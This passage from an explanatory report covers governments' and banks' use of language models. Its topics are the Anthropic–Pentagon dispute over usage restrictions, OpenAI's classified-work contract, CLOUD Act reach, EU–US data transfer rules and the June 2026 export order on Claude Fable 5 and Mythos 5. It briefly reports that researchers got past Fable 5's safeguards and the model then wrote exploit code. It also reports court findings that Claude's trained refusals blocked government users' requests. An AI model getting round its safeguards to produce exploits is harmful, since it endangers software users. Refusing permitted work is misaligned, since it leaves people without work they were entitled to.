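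| Top Secret | Such as reports that could expose an intelligence source | Isolated cloud regions or air-gapped machines | OpenAI models on Azure, air-gapped Gemini |

An ordinary public cloud is enough only below level 5. To meet level 5, Amazon and Microsoft use separate American regions for government customers, while Google mostly uses software to reserve capacity in its ordinary American regions. Level 6 is the first that requires physical isolation. Even an agency with Top Secret files doesn't have to buy its own servers, because Amazon and Microsoft both run isolated regions with cleared staff for such work.

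The table's information on Secret and Top Secret approvals comes from announcements by Microsoft and Google. Claude was approved for FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, but the Pentagon has since excluded it, so its approvals are currently of little use for defence work.

A server's location also doesn't determine who maintains it. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding level 4 and 5 data. The servers were in the United States. Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice for Pentagon systems within days of the report.

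### France, the European Commission and Singapore

France has stricter rules than the United States about who owns the cloud company, and applies them even to data much less sensitive than state secrets. To earn SecNumCloud, a security certificate from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, a provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and have its headquarters there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company individually and 39% together.

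A 2024 law requires French state bodies to seek this kind of protection when they put particularly sensitive data on a commercial cloud. The category includes data whose exposure could threaten public order, public safety, or people's health or lives. An American agency could send disability claims to a Moderate service, but under this law a French agency might need to use a SecNumCloud provider or one of the state's internal clouds, which the finance and interior ministries run. Classified information needs separate networks and approvals.

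The ownership test excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as direct suppliers, even if they build data centres in France, but it doesn't exclude their software. S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's technology in France, obtained the certificate in December 2025.

The European Commission has its own scoring system, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it published in October 2025 for a tender worth up to €180 million. It assesses bidders on eight objectives and rejects any bidder that misses the minimum level on one of them. It then calculates a score for the rest:

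*Sovereignty score* = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. Strategic control, operations and technology have 15% each, while law, security, and "data and AI" have 10% each. Environmental sustainability has 5%. The location of data matters mainly under "data and AI", so a provider that kept everything in Frankfurt but depended on American owners, chips and software could still score badly. The framework covers the Commission's own purchases and doesn't bind national governments, although they could copy it.

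Singapore also sorts its information into classes but cares less about who owns the cloud. Since 2018, its agencies have moved many of their less sensitive systems to American cloud companies. Officials can use Pair, a chat assistant from the Government Technology Agency, with information up to the class "Restricted". More sensitive systems may need isolated machines. In 2025, Google named the Government Technology Agency and two Singaporean security agencies among the early customers for the on-premises version of Gemini. These agencies may only be running small trials, but Singapore seems willing to use a closed American model for sensitive work if it controls the machine.

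### How many officials use language models

American civilian agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies. The agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These figures are now old, and one entry can be a small trial or an assistant for a whole department. They also don't show how many models ran on the agencies' own hardware.

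The Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini cleared for impact level 5. It has since added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over one million unique users after two months, and the department has since reported more than 1.6 million after six months.

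A senior official said that more than two million people used GenAI.mil in one week in September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Harper (2026) reported that about half a million were "power users" (*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

These numbers are very large for a workforce of about three million, but they don't measure how much work the models do. In the first six months, users wrote "tens of millions" of prompts, or between 12 and 62 each. The department also says that the tools cut many tasks from months to days, but it is promoting the platform.

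Getting a hosted model approved can take a long time. The Pentagon announced its GenAI.mil partnership with OpenAI in February 2026 but didn't add ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By the time a model is approved, its developer may well have released a better one.

The French tax administration hosts an open-weight model itself. It trained a version of Meta's Llama, called LLaMandement, to summarise amendments that members of parliament propose to bills, and officials use the summaries to prepare the minister's response. The administration used it for the 2024 finance bill, which had more than 5,000 amendments. Amendments become public anyway, so secrecy is a weaker reason for local hosting than it would be for tax files. But the administration could train the model on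 its own past summaries, and such a narrow task probably didn't need the strongest model available.

### What a developer can enforce on a classified network

A developer can try to prevent certain uses of its model by training it to refuse, filtering the traffic, or banning those uses in the contract. Trained refusals remain in the weights wherever the model runs. Filters help the developer only if it controls them or can see their results, and a contract is hard to enforce if the developer never learns of a breach.

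Anthropic gave up most of its technical control when it supplied Claude to the Pentagon. *Scientific American* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how national security customers use a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners.

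Once Anthropic has supplied its model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It can offer a new model, but the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each one before use. A monitor inside the system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore relies on the customer to keep its promise to follow the usage policy. Anthropic also described its lack of control over the model in an April filing to another court, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), which reported that the company had no "kill switch". The evidence comes from Anthropic's own witnesses, but the government didn't rebut it.

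### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other military uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025, the two sides started discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

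In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) defends the two bans on different grounds. He argues that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit this too. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mostly because he thinks current models make too many mistakes, though he accepts that such weapons may prove necessary one day. Anthropic offered to help with research to make these weapons more reliable, but he says the Pentagon didn't accept.

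The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should set the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

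Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Several civilian agencies cut off access within days.

A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the Pentagon's reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later traced the second claim to a December meeting, at which Anthropic said the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction in the contract. The Pentagon had good reason to dislike that offer, since a commander could hardly rely on a phone call during a missile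 attack. But the call would have loosened the restriction, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing anyway.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

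### OpenAI's agreement for classified work

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are essentially Anthropic's red lines. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept.

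Most of the limits in the published contract refer to existing law and policy. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons, for example, where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to these rules as they stood at the time, even if the Pentagon later relaxes its policies.

OpenAI relies on hosting to enforce the rest. It supplies the models only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It runs and can update its own filters, and it has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects the red lines. It considers this safer than relying mainly on a usage policy, which it says other labs have done. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

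| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Military uses outside two contractual bans | All lawful purposes, with limits that mostly refer to law and policy |
| Hosting | Inside systems that the developer can't enter | Cloud only |
| Can the developer check use? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Control after delivery | None over the installed model | Developer runs and updates the filters |

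On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban to their agreement on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said that it didn't reflect his considered views. His published argument about surveillance is more useful because it identifies a specific weakness in contracts that permit any lawful use. The March amendment partly addresses this weakness by covering purchased data. However, the new clauses prohibit "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon might argue that they don't cover data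 about Americans that it collects while investigating foreigners.

OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. This seems too strong, since a drone with a radio link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, although the link might be slow or an enemy might jam it. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites requires testing and human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI's filters and staff would therefore have to catch some uses that keeping the model in a data centre doesn't prevent, and outsiders can't check how well they do this on a classified network.

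Oddly, the Pentagon accepted this agreement while calling Anthropic a threat. Michael feared that a developer could interfere with a model during an operation, yet OpenAI kept more technical control over its service than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic shouldn't get the supply-chain label. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

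### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the label under one of the laws and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into its deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued mainly that it couldn't trust the company. Its lawyer had made a similar argument at a May hearing in the other case, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin found this fear hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour.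 The day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

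The rulings concern different laws and emphasise different technical risks. Lin looked closely at whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and the evidence was that it couldn't. The Washington judges focused more on what Anthropic had trained Claude to do before delivery. Running a model on isolated hardware removes the risk of later interference but not the risk from earlier training, because trained refusals are part of the model's weights.

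The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. An agency could try to train such refusals out of an open-weight model itself, but it usually needs the developer's help with a closed model.

The split leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude while Lin's order stands, but bars it from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing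 is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

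## Whether local storage protects against foreign orders and loss of service

If a bank or hospital outside the United States relies on an American AI company, the US government could order the company to hand over the institution's data or to stop providing the model. Storing the data in Europe prevents neither, because both orders bind the company wherever its servers are. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can't easily lose the model, but it may still receive an American order for its data if it does business in the United States.

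### The CLOUD Act's test of control

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland and refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

Under the US CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored outside the United States. The law applies to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, which seems to include companies that host language models. A warrant served on Microsoft in Washington can therefore require the company to hand over a complaint letter stored on a server in Frankfurt.

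The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) argues that the CLOUD Act gave investigators no new powers. It points out that France, Spain, Britain and many other countries also claim the right to demand data that companies store abroad. To read the content of messages, American investigators ordinarily have to convince a judge that a specific crime has probably occurred and that the account contains evidence of it, so they can't use the Act to browse a hospital's records.

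Congress didn't define "possession, custody, or control", but American courts have long used the same phrase in other rules. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) reviewed those cases in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”* and found that judges look at two kinds of control. A company has legal control if it has the right to obtain the data, and day-to-day control if it can access the data in its normal work. Complete control of either kind is usually enough. Judges tend to demand more from a company that is a party to the case than from an outsider, because a party has a reason to hide evidence.

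In the 1980s, a grand jury ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, to produce customer records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign secrecy laws forbade disclosure, and a court held it in contempt. An appeals court agreed that the United States could demand foreign records through a local branch.

A European bank with a New York branch might have to produce records from its servers in Paris, including the logs of a language model it runs there. But the order would go to the bank, which would know about it and could fight it in court, whereas a cloud company may receive an order that forbids it to tell the customer.

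Setting up a European subsidiary doesn't free an American company from US orders for data either. The Universität zu Köln's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for the German interior ministry, concludes that an American parent must produce data from its European subsidiary if it can make the subsidiary hand the data over. A parent that refused could be fined or prosecuted. Heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that the opinion became public through a freedom-of-information request, and that European cloud companies can also fall under the jurisdiction of American courts if they do enough business in the United States.

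Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a warrant for each person. A court that sits in secret approves the general rules once a year.

Under the GDPR, however, a foreign court order has no force by itself unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Microsoft could therefore have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law. American law gives providers a special right to object to such conflicts, but only where the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The EU had none when the Cologne lawyers wrote their opinion.

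### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The senators asked Carniaux, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* notes that the question covered data in EU data centres.

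"No, I can't guarantee that," he replied, according to the translation in it-daily's *Microsoft*. The executives also conceded that Microsoft can't refuse a valid American injunction, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened. AWS also says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. Outsiders can't confirm that the true number is zero, because these are the companies' own counts and American law lets them publish the number of national-security orders only in broad ranges. Still, a regional hospital is probably far more likely to lose patient files to a ransomware gang than to an American warrant. A defence ministry, or a bank that American prosecutors suspect of breaking sanctions, has more reason to worry about American orders.

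Cloud companies also point to customer-managed keys as a safeguard. The Cologne lawyers think a provider that stores only encrypted data and has no key probably has no duty under the CLOUD Act to produce the readable text. They warn, however, that American courts expect companies to preserve evidence and could punish a provider for cutting off its own access to the data. The provider bears that risk, and it is probably small for ordinary business encryption, which American companies sell openly.

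Sovereign clouds are the third reply, and how well they work depends on who owns them. European staff run Amazon's European cloud day to day through German companies, but Amazon owns those companies and probably keeps legal control. S3NS belongs to Thales and only uses Google's technology, so it would be harder to argue in an American court that Google controls the data. But Thales does business in the United States and might receive an order itself.

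Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would process conversations with its Copilot assistant inside 15 countries, including Germany and Britain. Microsoft still controls the data, wherever it is processed. Andrew Joint, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told Reuters in December 2026 that there was still a very strong argument that the CLOUD Act would apply to American companies' data abroad in some circumstances.

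### Why stored-data encryption doesn't protect a prompt

Encryption protects a stored file well by turning its text into characters that look random to anyone without the key, but a language model needs the actual words. Its software splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, and the model's weights turn those numbers into an answer. Encrypted text would produce the wrong tokens and therefore a meaningless answer.

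When a hospital holds its own encryption key, the cloud service requests access to the key, decrypts the patient's file and passes the readable text to the model. The hospital can later make the stored file unreadable again by withdrawing access. But while the model is drafting a discharge letter, the text is readable in the memory of a machine that somebody else runs.

An ordinary warrant under the CLOUD Act covers data that the provider already has. That includes a prompt the provider keeps for 30 days to check for misuse, but a provider that deletes everything after answering has nothing to hand over. Zero data retention may therefore protect a prompt better than customer-managed keys do.

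However, a wiretap order or a Section 702 directive can require a provider to copy messages as they arrive, and neither deletion nor a key for stored files prevents this. Confidential computing is designed to address this by hiding the text from the operator during inference. Institutions can also limit their exposure by sending less data. A bank that keeps its archive encrypted and sends the model one complaint at a time exposes much less than one that uploads the whole archive for the model to search.

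### Claude on Azure

A customer who picks a European region should also ask who operates the model there. For Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, the machines and the operator changed separately.

In April 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's question forum that Claude models bought through Azure ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, not on Azure machines in the region the customer had selected (Sondre, 2026). By the summer, Claude was running on Azure machines, and Microsoft let customers choose between a "Global" zone and an American one. Anthropic still operated the models, and according to InfoQ, automatic checks could flag text for its safety staff to review, and customer data might then leave Azure.

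A Dutch bank could therefore connect to a Swedish address while a computer in Virginia processed its prompt and Anthropic, in San Francisco, operated the model. A European zone would keep the processing in Europe, but Anthropic would still be the operator, and the US government could serve an order on either Anthropic or Microsoft. With OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft is the operator, so the bank has one fewer company to examine, but the US government could still issue the order.

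### The agreements on sending data to the United States

If the prompt goes to Virginia, the bank needs a legal basis for the transfer under the GDPR. The simplest is an adequacy decision from the European Commission. The Commission has issued three for the United States since 2000, and the European Court of Justice has annulled two.

Both cases grew out of complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The court struck down the first agreement, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. In the 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, it found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent court. Companies could still use standard contract terms, but they had to check whether the destination country's laws undermined those terms. If so, they had to add safeguards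 that fixed this or stop sending the data.

The Biden administration responded with an executive order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved the third agreement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, on that basis in July 2023. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported that more than 3,700 organisations had joined it by November 2026.

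Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court isn't independent and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, finding that the framework gave adequate protection when the Commission adopted it. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) describes this as the first court test the framework survived. Latombe appealed on 31 October, and Duball reported in November 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

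On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The ruling is a further problem for the framework because the FTC enforces the promises that companies make under it, and EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw it. Schrems announced a new legal challenge in *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026), but he had not filed it by 19 November.

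Officials on both sides think the framework is safe. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments.

Klingvall has a point, since the court annulled the earlier agreements over surveillance and weak remedies. But those rulings also make the review court's position more worrying, because it is part of the US Justice Department and its independence rests on an executive order that a president can change. Latombe directly questions that independence in his appeal.

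If the EU-US Data Privacy Framework is invalidated, a French bank could probably use standard contract terms instead, after checking American surveillance law, as many companies did in 2020. A German hospital, however, would have to stop sending patient data to the United States under section 393 of the Social Code. Running the model in Europe would avoid the transfer problem for both, but an American operator could still receive an American order.

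### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises press reports that Amazon's chief executive took this finding to the government.

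In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

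Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. That regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including those in countries such as Portugal.

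Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address wouldn't have been enough, since a hospital in Boston employs foreign doctors and a bank in London employs Americans. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

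Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass of this kind was no reason to recall a product. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could find the same flaws. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

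On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model that ordinary banks and hospitals had been able to buy, remained unavailable.

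The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for almost 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also promised to search for security weaknesses itself, help write standards for later models and report malicious use to the government.

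European politicians took the episode as a warning. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The order also made it easier to defend the measures on technological sovereignty that the European Commission had proposed earlier in June.

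The direct harm to European institutions was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, which is too short for a bank or hospital to have built an essential service on it, and customers could go back to an older Claude model the same evening. The institutions are more worried about the precedent, because a government letter took a commercial product off the market worldwide within hours, with no public hearing or notice to customers. If a bank suddenly lost a model it had used for two years, its staff might have to rebuild and retest hundreds of prompts in a hurry. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their continuity plans.

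A government can also delay foreign access without a formal order. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

### Controls on access and controls on weights

Lawyers doubt that Lutnick had the authority to do this. Export controls usually apply when someone sends goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and a Fable 5 user in Lisbon receives only the model's answers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau had said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

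American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. An engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague makes a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that, by the same logic, a foreigner's access to a model could be an export even when the foreigner and the model are both in the United States.

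Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating access to a model as a deemed export is a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The government could reply that a user can extract some of the model's abilities by collecting enough answers and training another model on them. But the regulations already exclude a similar case. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

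A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to annul the order. Members of Congress had already questioned its legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Even if a court agreed with them, a lawsuit would take much longer than the suspension did.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for some allied countries. It didn't cover open-weight models or restrict access to models over a network. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

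| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to | All developers of the most powerful closed models | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Controlled | Sending the weights abroad | Any export of the model, including access by foreigners |
| European bank using a hosted model | Free to continue | Cut off |
| European bank wanting a local copy of the weights | Might need a licence | Would need a licence |
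| In force | Never enforced | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

The January rule would have pushed European banks towards hosted models, because only the weights needed a licence. The June letter made hosted models look riskier. But a local copy of a closed American model isn't necessarily legally safer. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to the weights probably is a release of technology, so the US government would have a stronger case for blocking the delivery of weights to Frankfurt than for blocking a prompt from Frankfurt.

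### What on-premises hosting would have changed

An institution that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would not have lost service in June. The letter named two Anthropic models, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But the institution would not have had Fable 5 before the interruption either, and would have been using a weaker model throughout.

On-premises copies of closed models differ in whether they need a connection to the developer. An order that forced Google to cut contact with a customer would soon stop the connected version of Gemini. An air-gapped copy would keep running, because the developer can't reach it, but the customer might get no updates or repairs from the United States. The table shows how a hospital in Germany would fare under either kind of American order.

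| Arrangement | Could an order reach the patient's text? | Could an order like June's stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by an American developer | Yes | Yes |
| European region of an American cloud | Yes | Yes, for American closed models |
| Sovereign cloud that an American company owns | Probably | Probably, for American closed models |
| Sovereign cloud that a European company owns | Less likely | Probably, for American closed models |
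| On-premises closed model that needs contact with its developer | Probably only through the hospital | Yes |
| Air-gapped closed model | Only through the hospital | Not immediately |
| On-premises open-weight model | Only through the hospital | No |

A sovereign cloud protects data better than it protects access to an American model. S3NS should be able to run its own cloud services for a year without Google, but if an American developer had to withdraw its model, S3NS's customers would need another one. For continuity, using an open-weight model therefore matters more than using a sovereign cloud.

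Local servers also depend on American technology, since most use Nvidia processors. The January 2025 rule would have capped processor exports to many countries, including some EU members such as Portugal and Poland, although small orders were exempt. A bank's existing servers would have kept working, but a country could have struggled to build the large data centres that a domestic AI industry needs.

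Most interruptions have nothing to do with governments. A Microsoft outage on 13 November 2026 cut off email at banks around the world. A local model would have kept running, but local hardware also fails. The hospital in Magdeburg runs its model on one server with one AI processor, and if either fails, staff have no model until somebody repairs it. To be more reliable than a cloud company, a hospital would need at least a second server and someone on call at night. Keeping a tested open-weight model on standby, as in the Portuguese bank's exit plan, is cheaper and protects against both outages and government orders.

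### Banks' plans to bring data back

Many large banks say they want more control. AsiaOne's *European, Asian banks to boost spending on 'data repatriation'* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 December, describes a survey of 371 senior executives in Europe and Asia. "Data repatriation" here means moving data from public clouds, often abroad, into a bank's own data centres or a sovereign cloud in its home market. The banks expect to raise their spending on this from 8.7% to 13.24% of their technology budgets. By 2029 each large bank would spend an average of $196 million.

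The survey comes from Everpure, an American company that sells data storage and would profit from such a move. The survey's dollar figures are estimates. Everpure took the published revenues of large banks in eight countries, assumed they spend 3% to 5% of revenue on technology, and applied the executives' answers about their plans. It gave no spending figures for earlier years.

Reuters reports that spending will grow by 51% "per year", but this is probably the total increase in annual spending by 2029. Growth of 51% a year would more than triple spending in three years, while its share of the budget would grow by only about half. That would require the banks' technology budgets to more than double.

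The survey also covers data in general, not language models. A bank could move its customer records to a data centre in Madrid and still send extracts from them to a hosted model every day. Sukand Ramachandran of the consultancy BCG expects banks to move selected work gradually and to keep using the large technology companies, partly because AI has made data-centre capacity scarce.

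## What running a model locally costs in capability and money

An institution that runs a language model on its own hardware usually gets a weaker model and has to buy the machine. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests, but few hospitals or banks could run models that large. Most institutions would run much smaller models, which make more mistakes on long or specialised documents. The hardware can pay for itself if it is in use for most of the day, but the wages of a part-time engineer can cancel the saving.

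### The gap between open-weight and closed models

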